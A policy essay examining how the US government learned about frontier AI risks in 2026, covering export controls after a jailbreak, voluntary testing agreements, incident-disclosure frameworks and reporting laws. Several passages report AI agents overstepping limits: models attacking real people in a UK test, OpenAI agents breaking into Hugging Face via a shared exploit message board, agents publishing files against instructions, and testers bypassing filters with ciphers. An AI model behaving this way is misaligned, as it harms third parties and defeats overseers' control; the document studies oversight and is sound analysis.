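The finding seems to have been minor. By Anthropic's account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.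 Anthropic picked its own reviewer, but government testers could easily check its claim about the other models.

Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The administration was already fighting the company over a Pentagon contract. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic had cleared a list of 111 Mythos users with the government and then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company, according to Fortune (2026). However, a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that officials had asked Anthropic weeks earlier to cut off a telecoms company, and that Anthropic did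 so quickly.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and the two sides then talked for two weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let named partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, citing "significant progress". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests.

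Lutnick's letter of 30 June set conditions. According to DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose controls if the company broke these commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that their specific terms remain undisclosed. Anthropic thus acquired something close to a reporting duty, backed by the threat of losing its foreign customers, while its competitors had no such duty.

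### Would the old duty have helped?

Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* points out that Biden's order had required companies to share safety test results, including whether users could trick a model into bypassing its guardrails. Amazon's jailbreak was the same type of problem, which suggests that the government gave up a source of the information it was scrambling to interpret in June 2026.

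The government would probably not have learned of this jailbreak in time through Section 4.2. The section covered tests that developers ran on their own models, and Amazon found the jailbreak in Anthropic's model. A broad reading might have obliged Anthropic to report the finding once Amazon had shared it. But under the quarterly timetable that the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024, the next notice after Jassy's call would have been due on 15 July, 34 days later. Detailed answers would have followed in mid-August at the earliest, six weeks after the dispute ended.

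An earlier filing would have come closer. If Anthropic had sent a notice on 15 April, officials could have had detailed answers about its models by the middle of May. The answers would have described the new model's hacking skills, if Anthropic had tested them by then, but officials had already been worrying about Mythos since April. The answers would have included less about Fable's safeguards, because Anthropic doubled the staff working on those in the month before the launch. The order required developers to report who held a model's weights, not who could use the model, so it would not have covered the dispute over Anthropic's customers.

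The order would more plausibly have helped officials compare models. In June they had to judge whether Fable could do something dangerous that other models could not. If every large developer had been filing test results since 2024, an analyst might have checked this in an afternoon instead of relying on Anthropic's word. But the results would have had to be comparable, and the government had not yet made them so when the order ended. An anonymous source told Axios that an agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks might have averted the export controls. This is one person's speculation, but Anthropic also says no such scale existed, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google afterwards.

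Anthropic is also a poor test of the revoked order, because it was sharing models and results with the government anyway and a duty to report would have added little. The duty would have mattered more for a developer that told officials nothing, but nobody outside such a company would know what officials had missed. The order's own record is of little help, since mandatory reporting lasted less than a year after the January 2024 survey and the answers are still confidential.

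Even a statute doesn't guarantee quick access. The EU's AI Act already imposed duties on Anthropic, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August. The Commission instead got access to Mythos through an agreement with the company, which it confirmed on 1 June, about two months after the model's release, according to PPC Land.

Whether anyone would have acted on a report depends on when it arrived. In 2025 the Trump administration's leading voices on AI regarded warnings about what models could do as scaremongering, and a filing about a model's hacking skills might well have gone unread. By May 2026 senior officials were looking for this kind of evidence. Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under Biden, told Axios that the administration was now right to set rules for powerful models, "but we should never have been here".

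Reading such reports also takes specialists, and the government had been losing them. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Biden's adviser on AI said the government's grasp of the technology had improved over his four years there, but he feared it was now getting worse. Buchanan recalled hiring probably more than a thousand people across many agencies in 2023 and 2024. Since then, he said, the intelligence agencies had "bled a lot of talent", including the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, who was fired. Buchanan was defending his own record and disclosed that he advises Anthropic, among other companies. But Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) also reports deep cuts to federal security teams. Axios cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year for the work the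 administration had given it and had $15 million.

The people who decided what to do about Fable were not the ones companies had reported to under the old order. Bessent, who took Jassy's call, has no direct responsibility for testing AI models. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that he was at odds with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, over who should lead the response. A quarterly filing would have gone to an analyst at the Bureau of Industry and Security, who would then have had to get Bessent or Cairncross to read it.

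## What do voluntary testing agreements tell a government?

After Trump revoked the reporting duty, federal officials who wanted to know about an unreleased model mostly had to test it themselves, with the developer's consent. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a law firm's note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, traces this approach to 2023. That July, leading developers promised the Biden White House that they would test the safety and security of their systems before public release. The government had no office for testing frontier models until it set up the US AI Safety Institute, after Biden's order that October.

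The institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Unlike the reporting duty, they survived the change of president. The Trump administration renegotiated them to suit its priorities, and a spokesperson described them as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on 5 May 2026. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements. Three months later, it disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test.

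The institute has changed its name twice. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

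### What the testers receive

The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 evaluations so far, including some of unreleased advanced models. Staff from other agencies can take part through a taskforce called TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its founding members, which include the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA). The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials can use problems they would not want to show a company.

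Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) explains that these versions show testers a model's "unmitigated capabilities". Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 hacking tasks and completes eight of the other ten. Testers learn that it can do at least eight. If a version without safeguards completes 60, they know much more about what someone could do with a stolen copy or a good jailbreak. Testers also need the ordinary version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat. The American and British testers were testing this when they used ciphers to get round Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters.

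The UK AI Security Institute has published an example of what access can reveal. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity evaluations on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access on and key classifiers, the filters that block requests for help with hacking, turned off. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, sent deceptive emails, and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so the counts are weak evidence of which model is more dangerous.

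The institute then replayed the scenario with changes and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the testers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often described it as harmful. A company that had only asked its model that question could have truthfully reported that the model recognised the harm. The testers found the problem because they could run the model again with one fact changed.

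This government evaluation also reached people who had never agreed to take part. The institute said no harm resulted, and it began building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch similar behaviour sooner. It made the discovery about a month after Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to its first partners, which is a good reason for agreements to cover testing after release as well as before.

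### What happens to the results

CAISI has also published evaluations, including one of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it needed no agreement to test those because anyone can download their weights. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI still publishes on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) seeks comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it.

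Transformer also points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Some of CAISI's testing is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found little or found things the companies could not disclose.

Money probably explains part of the difference. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press puts the funding gap at eightfold, but leaves out a loan that Transformer counts. Legal power doesn't explain the difference, because the British institute can't compel companies to hand over models either. The British institute seems to have more influence inside its own government, where it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and its chief technology officer also advises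 the prime minister.

American officials can ignore CAISI's findings, and in June 2026 they apparently did. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the Commerce Department's directive of 12 June, and that the results had little influence on the decision. CAISI was also only "peripherally involved" when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. The centre lost two directors in 2026. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish it in statute and give it a budget of up to $20 million. This might make CAISI harder to abolish, but the bill would not require anyone to act on its test results.

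### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order on voluntary testing gave the security agencies the leading role. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Order 14409, required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up the new system within 60 days, but only required them to consult the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

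The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a company to train a model to pass them or to score low deliberately. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping people make biological weapons would fall outside the definition.

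Under the order, a developer can then ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the first outside companies get the model, which may be well before the public does. Under this timetable, officials could have had access to Mythos before its first 12 partners did.

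The order sets a maximum of 30 days and no minimum, while an earlier draft allowed up to 90. A month may be enough to run a benchmark, but it is a short time to explain a strange result. In August, the British institute's researchers said they still did not fully understand why the models in the July test had attacked real targets, and the institute published its replays of the test in October.

One section of the order also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only that section, though it should have reassured companies that feared a licensing system. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The clause also doesn't mention reporting. A rule that made companies tell officials about a new model, without letting officials block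 it, would not be a licence, but the order did not create such a rule.

Companies may still feel some pressure to take part. Levi and colleagues note that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. That disadvantage will matter more to developers that sell a lot to federal agencies, so the incentive may be weakest for the developers that officials know least about.

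The main limitation is that the NSA director can assess a model only if its developer submits it or it is already available.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On 4 August, three days after the 60 days ran out, the White House presented the resulting framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to it, and the administration decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it only through leaks, most of which Nolan collects.

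The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to launch-ready as possible. A mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, will review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees would have limited access.

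That last condition may require a company to cut back its own use of a new model while the government examines it, which would be a rare restriction on internal deployment. But by the time a model is nearly ready for launch, its developer may have been using it for months. A rule that starts in the last 30 days before launch would do little about that earlier use.

Smaller companies complain that a few large competitors are shaping the rules in private. Models with downloadable weights appear to fall outside the framework, and their developers are unsure whether they can submit them for testing. Some people think the exclusion helps these developers, because they will face fewer obstacles to catching up. Others fear that customers will move towards closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, although officials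 can download and test those without anyone's permission.

Outside researchers object that they can't judge the tests. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, said the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, made a similar complaint. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues against regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. Their agreement here is more significant because Thierer and Americans for Responsible Innovation disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy.

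There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, since publishing a set of hard hacking problems would help companies game the benchmark and might help attackers too. The case for keeping the definitions secret is weaker. Without published definitions, a company that was not at the White House on 4 August can't tell whether its next model is covered, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat similar models alike.

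### OpenAI's rules for disclosing incidents

Testing agreements deal with what a model might do, while a framework OpenAI published on 16 September 2026 deals with disclosing what its models have already done. It covers "misalignment", which OpenAI defines as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then work out what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to make it public.

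OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no target for complex cases. The most serious incidents are likely to be complex, so the targets mainly cover less serious ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) says that incident would have fallen into the category with no deadline.

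The first six reports are specific enough that another developer could look for the same behavior in its own logs. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a case from October 2025, when OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public data. The model couldn't find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and later tried to cite that file. In April 2026, a group of agents was told to use only local files, but one of them put the files on the public internet to share them with the others. However, the October case took about 11 months to become public, and OpenAI warned that the six reports were neither a full list nor a guide to how often such incidents happen.

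OpenAI also decides what to disclose. Before the framework existed, the company's officials chose not to tell the public that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports the company's explanation that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The new framework would probably cover the wiki case, since it includes unauthorised behaviour that falls short of a security breach, but OpenAI would still decide whether the public needed to know.

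Most of this information is published, so officials read it when everyone else does. OpenAI said it was also working on ways to report incidents to the US government. In October its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, promised Singapore that the company would alert affected agencies immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred. He gave no timetable and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*). He also supported setting rules through legislation or regulation, partly because some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to be notified at once.

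Anthropic has made a narrower promise, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety. The company committed to notify the US government if a model needs stronger protection than its "ASL-2" standard, the lower of its security levels then in use. Officials would learn from such a notice that a more dangerous model exists. But the notice depends on Anthropic's own assessment of the model, and other companies don't have to do the same.

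### What testing leaves out

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an OpenAI model used only for internal research. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was running with reduced safeguards in the company's own cybersecurity tests. A framework for testing nearly finished models shortly before release will not cover a model that has no release date. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, so its agreements can cover more than such a framework would, but only if the developer offers the model.

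Even a government test of that model might have missed the problem. OpenAI's researchers said at a security conference in August that they had traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial exploits and divided the work. This took weeks and depended on many agents having access to the same company systems. Testers who receive a single model in a clean, secure environment are unlikely to reproduce this behavior.

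OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the company adds protections against misuse by customers. A government tester with a launch-ready model can examine the customer protections thoroughly, but the test won't show whether the sandbox contained the model, whether anyone read the monitoring alerts, or whether a spy could have copied the weights. The tester also won't learn about recent incidents unless someone at the company discloses them.

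Defenders of voluntary agreements can reply that officials still learn more from using a model than from reading about it. Test results filed under the 2023 order were hard to compare, but CAISI can give the same problems to models from five companies and follow up on any odd result the same afternoon. Its staff also learn to read the companies' own results sceptically, which is hard to learn from filings. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a body set up by the leading developers, adds that voluntary contact lets a company brief officials on a new capability or on preliminary red-team findings.

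This argument is strong for capabilities and safeguards, where the British replays support it well, but much weaker for security, internal use and incidents, where the important facts are in a company's logs and its staff's memories. Voluntary access could in principle cover those too. Later in 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these assessors can get intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can question the engineers responsible. That is far more than the published descriptions of CAISI's agreements mention. OpenAI gave this access after a summer of embarrassing incidents and under a September accord with the White House, and it decides what each group receives based on what it thinks the evaluation needs.

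## Can personal relationships with companies stand in for a duty to report?

Testing agreements are at least written down, but some of the most important things US officials learned about frontier models in 2026 came from calls and private briefings that no agreement clearly required.

Dean Ball, who drafted most of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, explained in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* why personal contact suits the White House. Job titles mattered less there than he had expected. People gained influence by being useful in meetings, especially on AI, because many of their colleagues had no settled way of thinking about it. He said the chief of staff planned about 10 days ahead. An adviser on that schedule can't wait for a quarterly notice and then another month for answers, as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have meant, but can call someone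 who already knows the answer. Ball was talking about contact among officials, but a company scientist they trust can also help them sooner than a filing can.

Trust also affects how early a company shares a worrying finding with the government. Researchers may not know for weeks whether an alarming result matters, and a company that expects punishment or a leak will wait until it is sure. If the company knows from experience that an official will keep the finding confidential and won't overreact, it risks little by calling that official on the first day.

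Close contact also lets officials share information with companies. Anthropic can't easily judge whether an answer about nuclear technology would help someone build a weapon, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reports that the company spent a year working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, on a filter that blocks worrying conversations. Anthropic could not have built this filter if it had only filed reports. The project grew out of red-teaming that began in 2024, so it continued through a change of president.

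### The cryptography disclosures

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Someone who found a shortcut might be able to read private messages or forge the signatures that show software is genuine. That person therefore has good reason to tell defenders first and everyone else later.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

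*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies began private conversations with the NSA and CAISI in the summer, and that these stayed secret for months. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agencies that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

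A reporting law would probably not have done better. California's SB 53 does not list the discovery of such a weakness as a critical safety incident. The revoked 2023 order might have covered it as a red-team result, but under the timetable Commerce proposed, officials might have waited until mid-November for a full answer about a weakness found in mid-July.

Officials acted on what they heard. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers and relies on different mathematics. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, and suggested larger versions of established ones as a stopgap. British officials also knew of the discovery. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber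 Security Centre, said it was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

The NSA also wanted the companies to stop the research, or at least confine it to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency, but it had no evident power to make them. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. The joint statement announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that the tests were continuing. The companies did restrict access to the findings and tighten security around their most capable models, which partly addressed the NSA's concern that China might steal the work. A reporting duty wouldn't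 have let officials order a pause either, because it would only have given them information.

Telling the public went much less smoothly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of warnings that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum standards. On Wednesday, the NSA called for faster upgrades because of private disclosures from AI companies, while a separate government statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the affected systems, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the warning referred to Anthropic's paper. Bitcoin plunged. On Saturday, the companies and the administration issued coordinated statements to reduce alarm, and the companies clarified that the weaknesses they had reported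 privately were unrelated to the paper.

Even so, the government got an early warning of something important and kept it secret while preparing. Informal engagement succeeded here, but there are reasons to doubt that it would succeed with other kinds of news.

The weaknesses were in other people's mathematics, so a company that reports one shows how capable its models are without admitting any failure of its own. The company would find it much harder to call the NSA about stolen model weights or a safety test its staff had skipped.

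Fear may also have played a part. When the Commerce Department lifted its June export controls on Anthropic, it kept the right to reimpose them if the company stopped cooperating. If VandeHei's dates are right, the cryptography conversations began around then or soon after. OpenAI and Google were not under the same conditions, so fear of the Commerce Department can't be the whole explanation, but both had seen what happened to Anthropic.

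Outsiders also cannot check the companies' claim that they reported "promptly", because the companies have chosen not to publish the exact dates of their discoveries. The government may have heard within a day or after two months. The companies have also withheld their methods. There are good security reasons for that, but it is less obvious why the dates must stay secret.

### Officials who leave

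Trust between two people doesn't automatically pass to a successor when one of them changes jobs. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director of CAISI, and Axios reports that he was out after four days. According to a Washington Post account cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, the White House had realised that Burns used to work for Anthropic.

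Chris Fall, a neuroscientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over. Politico reported that he handled the June talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access to the two blocked models. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not explain why. Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent institute, became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

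The chain of command also changed. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House to work under the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously. If the arrangement works as they describe, some of the government's internal reporting about AI now also takes place through conversations.

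A company that wanted to warn the administration about a model in 2026 would have had to keep track of changes in who handled AI. The lead role on AI at the White House passed from David Sacks to Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent in the spring. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in October the president gave it to Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. CAISI's role was uncertain even when it had a director. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that in July the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies.

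There is no public evidence that the government lost any particular fact when Burns or Fall left. The cryptography conversations apparently continued through Fall's resignation and the months without a permanent director, probably largely because of the NSA, a code-breaking agency with tens of thousands of staff who would keep tracking a weakness in encryption after one official resigned. CAISI is tiny, so each departure takes away a larger share of what its staff know. The loss is also likely to be worst for the information that makes personal contact valuable, such as an engineer's passing remark that a result looked odd, because the official may never have written it down.

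### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Relations between Anthropic and the Defense Department were good in the summer of 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that the company had a $200 million defence contract and had just set up a national security advisory council. The council included two former senators, a former deputy director of the CIA and Patrick Shanahan, a former acting secretary of defence.

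Any goodwill the advisory council had earned did not prevent the conflict that began early in 2026, when talks broke down over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models in classified settings. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Lawsuits followed, and in late April Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. Axios reports that the White House at one point considered an executive order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely. The two sides were still in court on 1 May, when the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other AI companies for work on classified networks.

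Agencies began testing Mythos in April despite the quarrel, and Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI stayed in force. Around the start of May, Anthropic said it was discussing with officials which other companies should get access to Mythos. This suggests that a company can fall out badly with one department and keep talking to others.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic became less candid, because the government doesn't publish records of its briefings with companies. Outsiders can't compare what Anthropic told officials in February with what it told them the previous summer. Anthropic also had unusual bargaining power, because agencies needed to understand Mythos whatever they thought of the company. A developer with a less impressive model might have lost its contacts altogether, and officials would then have known less about it when they trusted it least.

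A legal duty to report would have helped here. A company that is suing the government still has to file its tax return, and Anthropic would still have had to report throughout the dispute.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that "regulating by contract" gives a great deal of power to whichever agency negotiated the contract. Other agencies then look for exceptions, because they don't want to be bound by another department's failed negotiation. In this case the exceptions were useful because they let testing continue, but they also meant that the government had no single policy towards Anthropic, and the company's access depended on which officials it contacted.

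### Regulatory capture and the movement of staff

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee, and it can happen without bribery. Officials who get most of their facts from a few companies may start to see problems as those companies do, and an official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Informal engagement also puts pressure on officials to be lenient, because they need the company's goodwill to keep receiving information. An official who responds harshly to a frank phone call may not get another. Tax inspectors can be unpopular and still receive returns, because filing is mandatory.

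People move freely between governments, policy institutes and AI companies. The author notes to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, show that six of its 18 writers and advisers had changed jobs by the time it appeared. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had gone from Carnegie to Anthropic and Dean Ball from another think tank to OpenAI, both of which SB 53 regulates. Michael Chen had gone from Oxford to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. Two others had joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and the last had moved to a research institute.

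Ball has worked on AI policy in the White House, at a think tank and at a frontier developer. He is also the former official who criticised the government's back-channel dealings with AI companies. His career doesn't show that any employer changed his views, and none of the job moves in the Carnegie notes was improper. The report also disclosed those moves, whereas no one discloses telephone calls between officials and companies.

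Very few people understand how a frontier model is trained, and most of them have worked for a company that trains one. If governments refused to hire them, officials would depend even more on the companies' own explanations. If the Washington Post's account is right, the White House lost this kind of expertise when it removed Burns as head of its testing centre because of the job that had probably taught Burns the most about the subject. Mandatory reporting also requires such expertise, since someone has to read the reports, and the best readers will often have written similar documents for a company.

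I find the reply convincing about hiring.

The benefit of employing former company staff is a weaker argument for private calls, because a government can employ them and still keep a record of what companies tell it.

In the United States in 2026, there is at least as much evidence of hostility and favouritism as of capture. A captured government would not have labelled a leading developer a supply-chain risk. But critics in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* fear that moving CAISI's staff closer to the White House could mute findings that companies dislike, or politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons. Others in the article expect the move to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

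### Personal contact against the six tests

As far as the public record shows, informal engagement covers few developers. VandeHei names three companies behind the cryptography disclosures. CNA reports that on 3 December officials met six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI safety accord in September: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not on the list. It may well brief officials in other ways, but outsiders cannot tell whether it or any smaller developer does so.

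The cryptography case shows that companies will volunteer bad news about what their models can do, but it provides little evidence about whether they would volunteer bad news about their own conduct. Their incentives suggest that they would be slower to disclose it, but this is an inference, and a company that trusted an official enough might still prefer to confess early.

The information governments get through personal contact can be very specific or very vague. The NSA learned enough to write technical guidance for network operators, although it does not say in the guidance that any of the listed methods has been broken. The verbal report of a jailbreak that led to the export controls in June, by contrast, was very vague.

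Whether anyone can check the information depends on the subject. A mathematical weakness is unusually easy to verify because an expert can follow the argument without trusting the person who made it, and the NSA employs many such experts. An official who hears that a company's internal monitoring works well would need the logs to check that claim, and a friendly relationship doesn't guarantee access to them. Outsiders also can't check what was said on the calls, which is why officials and Anthropic could give such different accounts of their conversations in June.

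Personal contact between officials and companies survived 2026 better than the turnover at CAISI would suggest, mostly because large agencies and written agreements supported it. Officials seem to want more of this support. At the 3 December meeting, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These promises are still voluntary, but a new official can read them without having met the people who made them.

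Very few people know what companies say in private. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He says it is not entirely clear why officials keep this oversight secret. He compares it to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how officials handled the encryption problem. Secrecy protected the public while the weaknesses had no remedy, but it also meant that a bank buying encryption software in September could not learn that officials and several AI companies were already worried about some of the mathematics behind it.

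## What must developers report under the laws now in force?

Laws in California and the European Union require the largest developers to report certain information. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, although the European Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that closely follow California's, and both take effect on 1 January 2027.

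### Which developers SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a tougher bill. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the vetoed bill would have required outside safety audits and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. SB 53, a compromise, mostly requires companies to disclose how they handle risk.

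The text, which AGORA archives, defines two tiers of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one intending to use that much. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. A company that fine-tunes someone else's very large model probably falls in neither tier, because the definition depends on the compute the company itself uses.

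Every frontier developer has to publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also have to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and tell the state about risks from internal use.

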